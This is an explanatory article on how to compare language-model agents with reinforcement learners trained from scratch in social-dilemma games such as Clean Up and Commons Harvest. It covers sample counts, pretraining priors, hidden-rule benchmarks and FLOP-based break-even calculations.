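# Matching Compute, Samples and Inference Cost When Comparing Language-Model Agents with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners Trained from Scratch

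## What is being compared, and why do the costs not line up?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. More recently, researchers have placed large language models in the same environments. The model reads a text description of the environment and replies with an action, usually without any training in that environment.

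Language-model agents and agents trained from scratch can be compared by their scores in the same game, but they use different resources to reach those scores. The scratch-trained agent is a policy network that starts from random weights and learns only by playing the game, often for hundreds of millions of steps before it is scored. The language-model agent may never have played the game, but its pretraining took a great deal of compute, and it takes far longer to choose each move. Whoever runs the comparison has to decide which of these quantities to hold equal, and that choice can determine which agent comes out ahead.

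Most of the games are sequential social dilemmas. They run over many steps, and each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all the agents do worse if they all act selfishly. Two of these games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, appear throughout the literature.

### The two games

In Clean Up, seven players share a map with a river and an orchard. A player earns one point for each apple eaten. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and apples stop growing once it passes a certain level. Any player can clean the river, but only a short way ahead, so they have to leave the orchard to do it while the others eat. Players can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits for 50 steps. These rules come from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which includes Clean Up in Melting Pot, a benchmark of 21 multi-agent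 games.

In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and the chance that an eaten apple grows back on any given step depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. If the number of nearby apples doesn't change, the average waits for the first three cases are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. An episode (one complete play of the game) lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch with only one or two apples left is nearly exhausted, and a bare patch never regrows. A lone player would have no reason to take a patch's last apple until near the end of the episode, but when there are other players, one of them may eat the apple that a player spares.

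The formal definition sorts policies into cooperating ones (they clean, or they hold back) and defecting ones. Write $R_c(l)$ and $R_d(l)$ for the average payoff to each sort when $l$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of nine such games, state the conditions as follows:

- Everyone cooperating pays better than everyone defecting: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
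- Everyone cooperating pays better than being the cooperator whom defectors exploit: $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
- Defecting tempts in at least one of two situations. Under "fear", defectors out-earn cooperators when few agents cooperate. Under "greed", they do so when many cooperate.

Since the conditions concern the payoffs of policies, researchers check them by training cooperating and defecting policies and mixing them. Hughes and colleagues did this for Clean Up in 2018, as *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) recounts. They made defectors by withholding the ability to clean from some agents during training, and cooperators by adding a small group reward for the rest. The game met the conditions, with greed as the motive to defect. Guo and colleagues also found greed in Clean Up, because the river needs at least three cleaners,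 and once it has enough, another agent earns more in the orchard. In the open version of Commons Harvest, they found that the motive was fear, because a single defector strips the patches that the others were sparing.

### How each kind of agent comes to act

An agent trained from scratch is not told the rules, and its first actions are random. In Melting Pot, its network passes an 88-by-88-pixel image of its surroundings through two convolutional layers, two layers of 64 units and a memory layer of 128 units. Judging by these layer sizes, the network has a few hundred thousand weights.

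Training alternates between play and correction. For Clean Up with the algorithm IPPO, the SocialJax settings run 256 copies of the game in parallel for 1,000 steps each. The algorithm then compares the reward that followed each action with the reward that a second output of the network, the value estimate, had predicted. Actions that beat the prediction become more likely and the rest less likely, and a new round of play begins. The correction follows proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises the average of

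$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the amount by which an action beat its prediction and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the SocialJax setting, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing a good action's ratio above 1.2 or a bad one's below 0.8, so one lucky batch of games cannot overturn the policy.

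IPPO (independent PPO) applies PPO to each agent separately and treats the other players as part of the environment. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) uses every agent's observations to estimate value during training, though each agent still acts only on its own. The two methods can have the same sample budget (the number of environment steps an agent may learn from before it is scored) but update at very different intervals. SocialJax gives both the same total number of steps for Clean Up, but its MAPPO settings collect 400 steps between rounds of updates, while its IPPO settings collect 256,000. MAPPO therefore goes through 640 times as many rounds of updates for the same number of steps.

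A language-model agent acts through a harness, the code that connects the model to the game. The harness writes a prompt containing the rules, what the agent can see, recent events and the available actions. The model replies in text, and the harness turns the reply into a move. The model's weights don't change, so anything the agent learns during the game carries forward only as text in later prompts. The most direct kind of harness queries every agent at every step, as *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does for variants of both games. Other harnesses use one reply for several steps. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the model names a subgoal, such as a coordinate, and a hand-written pathfinding routine works out the steps.

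### Where the costs fall

The table sets out the typical case on each side. Its step counts for the scratch-trained agent are those of SocialJax and Melting Pot.

| Cost | Scratch-trained agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | None | Very large; the developer spends it once, and every later use of the model shares it |
| Training compute in the game | Nearly the whole bill: simulating the game and updating the network | None while the weights stay fixed |
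| Environment steps before scoring | About 3 × 10⁸ to 10⁹ | Often none, although the agent may carry notes from one scored game to the next |
| Information supplied in advance | An observation format and a reward signal, but no rules | Rules, available actions, often coordinates and route-finding, plus whatever the pretraining text held about such games |
| Inference compute per decision | One pass through a small network | One or more calls to a model with billions of weights, each with a long prompt |
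| Response latency | Milliseconds or less | Seconds, sometimes tens of seconds |

In each of the first three rows, one side or the other uses little or nothing, so there is no obvious neutral way to convert one quantity into another. If an experimenter gives both agents the same few thousand environment steps, the scratch-trained agent will still be close to random. Even half a million steps can be too few. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that learn a model of their world, limited IPPO to 500,000 steps in four other Melting Pot games, a two-thousandth of Melting Pot's own allowance, and IPPO struggled to learn adequate visual features. If the experimenter instead counts the language model's pretraining and gives the small network the same amount of computation, the network gets far more than in any of these experiments.

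The information row is harder to quantify and easy to overlook. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that people had to write the game's rules and mechanics into their agent's prompts. An agent trained from scratch must discover for itself that a dirty river stops apples growing, though its designers help it in another way by choosing the reward it learns from. IPPO agents rewarded only for their own apples end up scoring near zero in Clean Up, while agents that share the group's reward learn to clean.

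Inference cost also varies a good deal between language-model agents. In *Hypothetical Minds*, the module that guesses another player's strategy makes eight model calls each time it runs, but only two once a guess has proved reliable. Harder opponents therefore require more inference per decision, which a single per-move figure would hide.

### Steps, transitions and decisions

Researchers report training length in either environment steps or agent transitions, and often call both "steps". An environment step is one tick of the game, in which every agent acts once. An agent transition is a record of what one agent saw, did and received in that tick, so one environment step with $N$ agents yields $N$ agent transitions.

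Leibo and colleagues trained each agent for 10⁹ steps, with all the agents present in every episode. Clean Up has seven players, so a run took 10⁹ environment steps and produced 7 × 10⁹ transitions, 10⁹ for each agent. In Commons Harvest, which has 16 players in Melting Pot, the same number of steps produced 1.6 × 10¹⁰ transitions.

SocialJax lists 3 × 10⁸ "total timesteps" for its seven-agent Clean Up, which could mean environment steps or individual agents' transitions. If it means environment steps, the agents generated 2.1 × 10⁹ transitions. If it means transitions, the game ran for only about 43 million steps. By default, IPPO in SocialJax trains one shared network on the experience of all seven agents. If the figure counts environment steps, that network was trained on less than a third as many steps as a Melting Pot agent but about twice as many transitions, so which of the two appears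 better trained depends on the unit used.

Language-model agents add another unit, the decision. One decision can span many environment steps, as when a single reply sends an agent across the map, so the number of model calls is a poor measure of how long the game ran.

### What researchers have compared so far

Melting Pot, the common reference point, tests whether trained agents cope with players they have never met, though people often use it more broadly. Researchers train a population on a game, then place some of its members, without further learning, among unfamiliar "background" players. The score is the average return of the agents under test. In one Clean Up scenario, four of these agents join three players who never clean. In another, three join four players who clean almost all the time, so the sensible response is to eat apples rather than clean. Leibo and colleagues tested three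 reinforcement-learning algorithms and variants trained on the group's reward, but no language models, on more than 80 such scenarios. In Clean Up, only the group-reward variants did significantly better than random.

The design matters for any comparison with a language-model agent, because that agent always plays with unfamiliar partners, whereas a trained population scored among its own members avoids this difficulty. Leibo and colleagues found agents that scored well with their training partners but poorly in the scenarios.

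*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to bring language models into Melting Pot. Three agents played on a Commons Harvest map with six apple trees, using GPT-4 to choose actions and GPT-3.5 for most of the other reasoning. The models had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so the researchers wrote a generator that describes each object in a sentence with its coordinates. The prompts explained how apples regrow and that a tree can die.

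The study mainly compared prompts. Some agents were given no personality, some were told to cooperate and some were told to be selfish. Further groups were also given a definition of cooperation or selfishness in this game. Over ten simulations of each prompt, the agents without a personality earned the most reward per agent and the cooperative ones the least. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative agents seldom firing the beam, which was the only direct way to stop another agent from stripping a tree. The instructions had little effect on how often agents tried to take a tree's last apple.

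Reinforcement learners appear in only one scenario, where two language-model agents played with two bots from Melting Pot's background population. The bots earned more on average, though in half the runs at least one language-model agent beat a bot. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the bots' makers had trained them to over-harvest and attack as a test for other agents, and in this experiment they moved half as often as the language-model agents. The language-model agents emptied more trees according to the paper's text, but the bots did according to a figure caption. The main experiments used the agent without a personality as the baseline, and the researchers trained no IPPO or MAPPO agent on their map.

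They report that an average run without personalities cost $8.57 and took 151 minutes. With at most about 100 rounds and three agents, that comes to roughly 3 cents and 30 seconds per high-level action, or more if a run ended early. The delay did not disadvantage the agents, because the game advanced only when they moved.

Cross and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They tested a GPT-4 agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios against PPO agents they had trained themselves and against published results for OPRE, an algorithm that learns strategic responses to other players. They put the training of these baselines at more than a billion steps. The GPT-4 agent did best in three of the four games: two versions of rock-paper-scissors and a cooking task. OPRE did best in the fourth, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was the only game of the four in which individual and collective interests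 conflict. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE did better there because it gathered resources more efficiently, while their agent often crossed the map for items it could have picked up nearby. They did not test Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

Later work on those two games has mostly evaluated either trained reinforcement learners or language models, not both. SocialJax evaluates only reinforcement learners. OpenSocialJax evaluates eight language models and a scripted greedy player, but no trained learner. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tunes small language models for both games. In Commons Harvest, the untuned model had emptied every patch by about step 200, while the tuned one kept about 2.5 of the six patches alive through step 400. Tuning also gives the language-model agent an entry in the table's second row, where it otherwise has none.

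Expense may explain part of the gap. Guo and colleagues say that training in the original Melting Pot requires over 1,000 CPUs, and the code behind its published baselines is not public. Training in SocialJax is at least 50 times faster, so a small laboratory can now train a modern baseline. Reusing a score from another paper is still risky, because games with the same name can differ. Clean Up in SocialJax has seven agents and 1,000-step episodes. The OpenSocialJax variant has five agents, 400-step trials and hidden rules about which tools clean which waste. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write programs that play the game, an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, whereas in Melting Pot it loses only time.

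## Does a language-model agent really use zero environment samples?

A language-model agent can play a game without any training in it, and in that sense it uses zero samples. But it can still get experience of the game from four sources that a count of training steps leaves out: text about the game in its pretraining data, rules and advice in the prompt, records that the harness keeps during play, and the trial runs in which developers adjusted the prompt and the harness.

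### How experience gets in

Researchers have published work on Clean Up since 2018, so a model may have read its rules and accounts of which strategies fail. The simplest check is to ask the model. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a check on twelve models, which were told not to invent anything. All eight open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) reported no familiarity with Clean Up, while answers varied among the four accessed through companies' interfaces.

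A model's answers about whether it recognises a task are weak evidence. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asked small models whether they recognised classic social experiments, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. Knowledge doesn't always help a model act, either. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o had knowledge of one game's content but failed to take the corresponding action when it played. A model can also show familiarity without being asked. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Gemini 3 translated numbers into the colours used in the foundation's older puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Nobody can convert pretraining text into environment steps, so the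 practical option is to remove its influence by using a new or disguised game.

The prompt is easier to inspect, because experimenters can list the facts it supplies, delete them one at a time and measure how far the score falls. The standard prompt for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, contains little beyond the statement that this is a game, the instruction to win and the reply format. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give their agents more information than that, but no payoff table. The agents share a renewable resource and have to infer from results what harvesting and punishing do. The researchers worry that when rewards follow visibly from actions, a model can retrieve a cooperative strategy from pretraining without reasoning about the game.

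Records are the only route already measured in environment steps. If an agent carries notes through five games, its fifth score rests on four earlier games of experience, and its sample count should include them. Clearing the notes before each game removes this route. Keeping or discarding records can change the result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. With a provider's adapter it reached 99.9%, though EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) shows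 that the two runs also differed in reasoning effort.

Developers also add experience when they watch an agent fail and rewrite its prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to games they had not. To count this experience, developers would have to log every game they ran while building the agent. They could instead exclude it by freezing the prompt and harness before running any of the scored games. Agents trained from scratch need the same treatment, because a figure such as SocialJax's 3 × 10⁸ steps covers one training run, not the runs used to choose its settings.

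### Chollet on priors and experience

François Chollet makes the general case for this kind of accounting in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a high score on a known task reveals little about general ability, because developers can achieve it by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying more training data (experience). His example of relying on experience is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations and, in a new one, uses the nearest match. Given unlimited play to fill the table, it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. At the other extreme is a program that encodes an engineer's own solution and so relies entirely on the engineer's intelligence.

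A scratch-trained agent gets its skill mostly from data, while a language-model agent gets much of its skill from pretraining and the prompt, so their scores alone don't show which one made better use of what it had. Chollet proposes controlling for priors, experience and how far the test is from anything the system or its developers have encountered. He asks evaluators to know what the priors are and take them into account, not to eliminate them, since no system can learn from data without some assumptions about it.

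ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet helped to design, puts this into practice by counting the actions an agent takes the first time it plays private games. Each level's score is the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the agent's, squared and capped, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1%. The score measures samples rather than compute, because thinking between actions doesn't affect it.

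Keeping games private doesn't fully rule out relevant experience from pretraining, because developers can train on similar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format became public. On Witness, a separate private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results would be consistent with training on similar games, but they don't establish that Anthropic did this.

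Chollet's argument applies to claims about learning ability. He accepts that using more data to raise skill is a fair strategy for anyone who only wants skill at the task. A laboratory that needs a good Clean Up player can therefore ignore where the skill came from, unless it also wants to claim that the player worked out the dilemma from little experience.

### What people bring to a video game

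Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much priors help people by changing a game so that those priors were less useful. Forty people finished the original, a simple platform game, in about 3,000 key presses, while a reinforcement learner needed about 4 million. Dubey and colleagues then redrew the game so that its pictures no longer gave clues to what things were or did, without changing its structure. A new group of forty people needed about 6,500 key presses, and the learner still needed about 4 million. The learner's disadvantage therefore shrank from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

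The main experiments used a larger game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and opens a door. Each version had 120 new players, who were told nothing about the goal.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
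| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge of objects masked | 20 | 40 |

Many players gave up on the last version before finishing, so its average may understate the difficulty. Misleading pictures slowed people more than plain blocks did, so misleading knowledge can be worse than none. In another small game, thirty people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed hidden rewards on the way. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

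To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learner on redrawn versions of the smaller game, since the larger one was too hard for it. Averaged over five successful runs, its results did not change significantly when they masked what objects were, where they were or what the player could do with them. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar image patches similarly wherever they appear. Melting Pot's agents also have convolutional layers, so even a network with random starting weights has some assumptions built in.

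### The same test on language models

For a language model, the equivalent is to change the words that describe the environment but keep its rules. This would not affect a scratch-trained agent that receives arrays of numbers, so any fall in the language model's score would show how much it had relied on familiar meanings. If the score holds up, the model may have reasoned from the rules, or it may have recognized the original environment despite the new words.

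*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) encountered this problem when it disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe played on a magic square. Models played the disguised version about as well as the original, but their written reasoning often identified it as tic-tac-toe. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the symbols in formal descriptions of 35 games and found that models predicted later positions only slightly less well. Random strings reduced performance less than generic labels such as "term1".

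Disguising a game's labels can also lower an agent's score by confusing it. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a game about discovering tools, labels made of pronounceable nonsense words led Claude Opus to invent a fantasy game with magical objects and false victory messages, and it solved only 24 of 40 episodes. Experimenters should therefore try several sets of labels before attributing a lower score to lost knowledge.

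In social dilemmas, the wording of a prompt affects models' choices as well as the knowledge they draw on. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business with the same payoffs, raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The estimate is based on reconstructed published rates for three models, not new runs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic stories and found that adding explicit payoffs moved them towards self-interested play. When the story was removed, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A high cooperation score in a prompted game may therefore be partly due to the story.

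Changing the payoffs is a sharper test, because memory of the original game and the new incentives then favor different actions. Bin Tareaf altered a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, a familiar last move in the original game, even though defecting no longer gained it anything. In another experiment, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally earns nothing, but in the altered version it earned 40 points, so the best policy was to refuse any lower offer. Only one of twelve models did so. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, so its cut-off was near the one usually reported for people in the original game.

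In Bin Tareaf's study, the order of a list also made six models look as if they were reproducing a known experiment. They settled on a shared name very quickly when every agent saw the candidate names in the same order. Agreement took longer when each agent got its own shuffled list, which suggested some real coordination. All twelve models in the study were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results establish little about the strongest models.

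### Hidden rules in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Another way to prevent a model from relying on memory is to use rules that its training text could not contain. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) does this with new text games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. OpenSocialJax, released in October 2026, does the same for the two social dilemmas.

In its version of Clean Up, OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into mid, mid into light, and light into water. They make cleaning tools by picking up two base tools in order. With four kinds of base tool there are 16 ordered pairs, and seven of them have an effect: five each clear light waste of one hue, and two lighten darker waste of any hue. The game assigns the seven effects to different pairs at random, which gives

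$$\frac{16!}{9!} = 57{,}657{,}600$$

possible sets of rules. OpenHarvest has apples of five colours that pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, the game shuffles which stage pays most and, separately, which stage regrows fastest. That makes ten independent orderings of three items, or $(3!)^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ sets of rules.

These totals make it very unlikely that a model has memorised the answer, but they don't measure how much an agent has to learn. It can find every recipe by testing at most 16 pairs, and every apple's payoff by tasting at most 15 combinations of colour and ripeness.

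Guo and colleagues ran teams of five copies of each of eight models, on three seeds per game. Each episode keeps one set of rules and one map for five trials of up to 400 steps. A full episode gives a team 2,000 environment steps, or 10,000 agent transitions, and requires nearly as many model calls. The agents can learn the hidden rules only by playing, so those steps are a meaningful sample count. An agent has no experience of the rules when the first trial starts and up to 1,600 steps of experience when the fifth starts.

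The harness stores much of the agent's memory. It lists every tool pair the agent has fired and the result, or every payoff and regrowth time the agent has observed. It also summarises earlier trials, tracks where the agent last saw the others, and states what each available move would do. The agent writes its own notes on strategy and condenses them into a short list after each trial. An agent trained from scratch would have to keep all of this in its network's memory.

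In OpenCleanup, agents made most of their rule discoveries in the first two trials. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 31% of its steps exploring in the first trial and 1% on average afterwards, and its teams got their first apple at step 47 on average, down from step 157 in the first trial. In OpenHarvest, agents kept learning payoffs through all five trials but didn't always use them. By the end, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each knew 76% of the payoffs, but Claude took 72% of its apples at the best-paying stage and averaged 13.5 points per agent, while DeepSeek took 37% at that stage and averaged 8.9. *Learn2Play Bench* likewise reports that agents can learn rules and still struggle to turn them into a strategy.

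More experience sometimes led to worse play. Guo and colleagues measured how widely agents shared the cleaning with an effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 when all five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the cleaning. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns stayed high, so the agents had probably specialised. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less and had lower returns. Some agents wrote in their notes that harvesting gave high returns while others cleaned, and planned to keep harvesting. Several models would score better in a comparison that stopped after the second trial than in one that ran to the fifth.

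No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial. The Claude team's orchard lasted much longer than the others, but from the third trial onwards its agents concluded that leaving apples unpicked mostly helped their rivals. When Guo and colleagues put five different models in one game, Claude kept cleaning the river at a cost to its own return, and the mixed team gathered more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In the orchard, Claude stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as fast as they did for the weaker teams. With three seeds per game, small differences between models mean little.

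Hiding some of a game's rules prevents a language model from relying on pretraining for those rules, but not for the rest. The OpenCleanup prompt names the game in its first line, then explains that apples need a clean river and that cleaning helps everyone. The OpenHarvest prompt leaves out the name but explains how regrowth depends on nearby apples. The teams still emptied the orchard, so ignorance of regrowth can't explain why. Developers' experience also shaped the setup. Guo and colleagues switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning after seeing it run too long, and one sample reply in the OpenCleanup prompt includes a tip about testing tools efficiently. Rerunning the games without the name, the regrowth rules and the tips would show how much each contributes.

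No matching reinforcement-learning figure exists yet. Guo and colleagues describe training agents that adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. Training on a single set of rules would be easier, but the network could store that set's recipes in its weights and have nothing left to discover when scored. For a fair comparison, an agent would train across many sets of rules, then play five trials under a new set, keeping what it learned between trials. This would require two sample counts, one for training and one for the final 2,000 steps. For the language model, pretraining replaces the first count, and its size, if known, is given in compute rather than steps.

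## What does each side spend on computation, and who should be charged for pretraining?

Pretraining, training in the game and play all consist of arithmetic, so an experimenter can measure the computation each uses in the same unit, the FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals. Most researchers accept the short formulas for counting FLOPs, but they disagree about what to put into them, and most of all about how much of the pretraining to count.

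### Estimating the arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every one of its $N$ parameters by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about $2N$ FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. A model that trains on $D$ tokens therefore needs

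$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \text{ per token.}$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this accounting. The accounting omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text but adds only a few per cent for prompts of several thousand tokens.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these, $N$ is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would make the estimate 18 times too high.

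Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is a simpler case because every token passes through all 27 billion parameters. Google trained it on 14 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (2.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.4\times10^{13}) \approx 2.3\times10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

When it reads a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it spends about 2.2 × 10¹⁴.

The same reasoning works for a network trained from scratch. It makes one forward pass to choose an action. Each time the learning algorithm trains on that transition, it makes another forward pass and a backward pass, which takes as much compute as two forward passes. The SocialJax settings for IPPO in Clean Up go over each batch twice, so every agent transition takes the equivalent of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 forward passes. Seven agents playing 3 × 10⁸ environment steps produce 2.1 × 10⁹ transitions. If a forward pass takes ten million FLOP, which is plausible for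 a small convolutional network with an 11-by-11 grid as input, the whole training run takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, excluding the compute needed to run the game. That is one fifteen-millionth of the compute used to pretrain Gemma, but about 680 times what Gemma uses to read a single prompt.

### The break-even point

One equation covers both agents:

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{P}{K} + A + Tc$$

Here $P$ is the cost of pretraining, $K$ is the number of uses that share it, $A$ is the cost of adapting the agent to the game, $T$ is the number of decisions it makes and $c$ is the cost of each decision. For the scratch-trained agent, $P$ is zero and $A$ is the training run. For a language-model agent with fixed weights, $A$ is only the trial games that developers ran while writing the prompt. With the subscripts $s$ and $l$ for the scratch-trained and language-model agents, the two totals are equal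 at

$$T^* = \frac{A_s - A_l - P/K}{c_l - c_s}.$$

If $T^*$ is positive, the language-model agent uses less total compute than the other agent until it has made $T^*$ decisions, and more after that. If the amortised pretraining compute, $P/K$, is larger than all the compute used to train the other agent, the language-model agent never uses less.

A worked example needs a training time, and Guo and colleagues give one for Coins, the simplest game in SocialJax. Two players collect coins in a room, and each coin belongs to one of them. Any coin earns its collector a point, but taking the other player's coin costs that player two. The example makes these assumptions:

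- Training lasts 10⁹ steps and takes three hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, the limit that Guo and colleagues report.
- The chip runs at its peak 16-bit speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second throughout, so training costs at most 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- The language model has 27 billion parameters, all active, and reads 4,000 tokens per decision. Its reply is short enough to ignore.
- Five agents play five trials of 400 steps, as in OpenSocialJax, and the harness queries each agent at every step.
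- Pretraining, prompt development and the small network's own cost of playing count as zero.

Each decision then takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an episode of 5 × 400 × 5 = 10,000 decisions takes 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model matches the compute of the entire Coins training run after about 15,600 decisions, a little over one and a half episodes. OpenSocialJax uses three seeds per game, and playing three full episodes takes nearly twice as much compute as that training run.

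This comparison covers only cost. Coins is much easier than OpenCleanup, and a network that learned Coins couldn't play OpenCleanup. Nobody has measured the cost of training an agent for OpenCleanup's hidden rules.

### How far the assumptions move it

The prompts that Guo and colleagues print for OpenCleanup provide a check on the token count. The fixed instructions and one sample step message total roughly 15,000 characters. Ordinary English has about four characters per token, but these prompts are full of coordinates and symbols, which take more tokens. A fair estimate is 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the token count in the example is at the low end.

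Prompt caching, by contrast, reduces computation. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a new prompt begins exactly like an old one, the provider can reuse the stored results for the shared beginning and compute only the rest. In OpenCleanup, the fixed instructions come first and make up about half of the prompt, so caching could roughly halve the computation needed to process it.

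Two details of the harness limit further savings from caching. The step message opens with a progress line containing the step number, so the reusable part ends there, even though some later blocks, such as the summaries of earlier trials, stay the same for hundreds of steps. The instructions begin by naming the agent, so agents A and B can't share a cache. Moving the step number and the agent's letter to the end of the prompt would save computation without changing the information the model gets.

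Reasoning adds generated tokens, each of which takes the same $2N$ FLOP. Guo and colleagues capped the reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B at 3,000 tokens. Reasoning of that length would almost double the compute the 27-billion-parameter model uses per decision.

The table shows how these changes affect the break-even point. The last column uses Clean Up instead of Coins, and the training time for Clean Up is an estimate. Scaling the Coins time by the number of agents, seven instead of two, gives 3.2 hours for 3 × 10⁸ environment steps. Scaling it by the two games' relative speeds with 4,096 copies running in parallel gives 5 hours.

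| Language-model agent | Tokens computed per decision | FLOP per decision | Break-even against Coins | Break-even against Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 15,600 | 16,000–26,000 |
| Reads 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 13,000–21,000 |
| Reads 4,000, half of them cached | 2,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 31,200 | 33,000–52,000 |
| Reads 4,000, then reasons for 3,000 | 7,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8,900 | 9,400–15,000 |
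| Reads 4,000, half of them cached, then reasons for 3,000 | 5,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 13,000–21,000 |

None of these changes moves the break-even point by much more than a factor of two. Model size matters more. A 4-billion-parameter model that processed the same 4,000 tokens without reasoning would break even with Coins at about 105,000 decisions, or ten episodes.

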